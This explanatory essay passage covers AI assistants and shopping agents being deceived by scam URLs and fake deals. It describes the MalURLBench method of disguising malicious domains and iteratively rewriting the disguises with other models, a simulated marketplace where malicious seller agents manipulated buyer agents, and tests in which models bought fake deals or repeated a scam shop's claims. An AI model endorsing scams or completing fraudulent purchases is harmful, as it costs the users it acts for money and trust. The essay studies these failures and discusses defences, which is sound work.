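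Researchers have studied marks in browsers for two decades, but much less is known about how people act on labels and citations in an AI answer. The browser results may not carry over exactly, because an assistant presents a link as part of its own advice. In F-Secure's *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam*, an employee of the security company asked ChatGPT about a sweater from a scam advertisement. ChatGPT identified the shop, repeated its "retirement sale" price of $59.99 and its claim that only six were left, mentioned some negative reviews, and suggested paying by credit card. A reader who wanted the sweater could easily have taken this as encouragement. This is only one case, and nobody measured how a group of shoppers would have acted.

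### When a model reads the address

An AI agent that opens pages or buys things for its user may never show them a link. The model then has to judge the address, and it can make the same mistake as the people who thought tinyurl.com was Google.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 61,845 addresses to test this in *MalURLBench*. They took the domains of real malicious sites and added reassuring words before or after them, such as "videos-picked-just-for-you" before the criminal's domain. The addresses covered ten situations, including parcel tracking, job searches and online shopping. The researchers gave 12 models the addresses, with a prompt telling them to watch for attacks, and recorded whether each model accepted each address. Over the whole test, the models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the addresses.

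When a kind of disguise fooled a model less than 10% of the time in some situation, the researchers had other AI models rewrite it and tried again, for up to ten rounds. Averaged over the ten situations, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 14% of the original addresses and 32.9% after the rewriting. The 14% is closer to an attacker's success rate on a first attempt, while the 32.9% describes a persistent attacker who can practice on the model.

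Most of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2, were old by the end of 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The score also counts only malicious addresses that a model accepted, so a model that refused every address would get a perfect score. The models saw only the text of the address, whereas a real agent could also look at the page or check the domain's registration date.

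The team trained a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on 280 labeled examples from the shopping situation and tested it on the others. Its acceptance rate fell by 30 to 99 percentage points, depending on the situation. But these disguises would not have affected a lookup at all, because the attackers could change only the parts of the address around the registrable domain.

Choosing a purchase is harder than judging an address. In November 2025 Microsoft published an experiment in which AI agents bought from other AI agents in a simulated marketplace. Sumsub (2025), a company that sells identity checks, reports that the marketplace had 100 buyers and 300 sellers, all using fake money. Malicious sellers manipulated the buyers with tactics such as fake reviews, and the buyers tended to take the first acceptable offer without comparing the rest. OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in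 Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) did not classify the results as an AI incident, because nobody was harmed.

More recent models also fall for fake offers. *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine models did 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. They bought the fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If every model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

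This test recorded what the models did, while *MalURLBench* recorded only what they said they would accept. The models responded very differently to the same fake deal, but the test can't show how often real shopping agents meet such offers, because the tester put the deal in front of them. A domain check might not have prevented the purchases. It can catch a shop that imitates a known brand, but a dishonest seller can offer a fake discount on its own domain.

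A badge is also a poor safeguard for agents. Shopping agents tend to favor products that carry a platform's endorsement, so they might respond to a badge more readily than people do, even a fake one that a criminal typed into the page. It is safer to put the check in the software that opens pages and sends payments, which can block an address whatever the model concludes about it.

If an agent asks the user to approve every shop that isn't in the registry, the user will soon approve them all out of habit. The agent could instead look for the same product at a listed shop and ask the user only when it can't find one. That would keep the questions rare, but small shops that haven't enrolled would lose sales.
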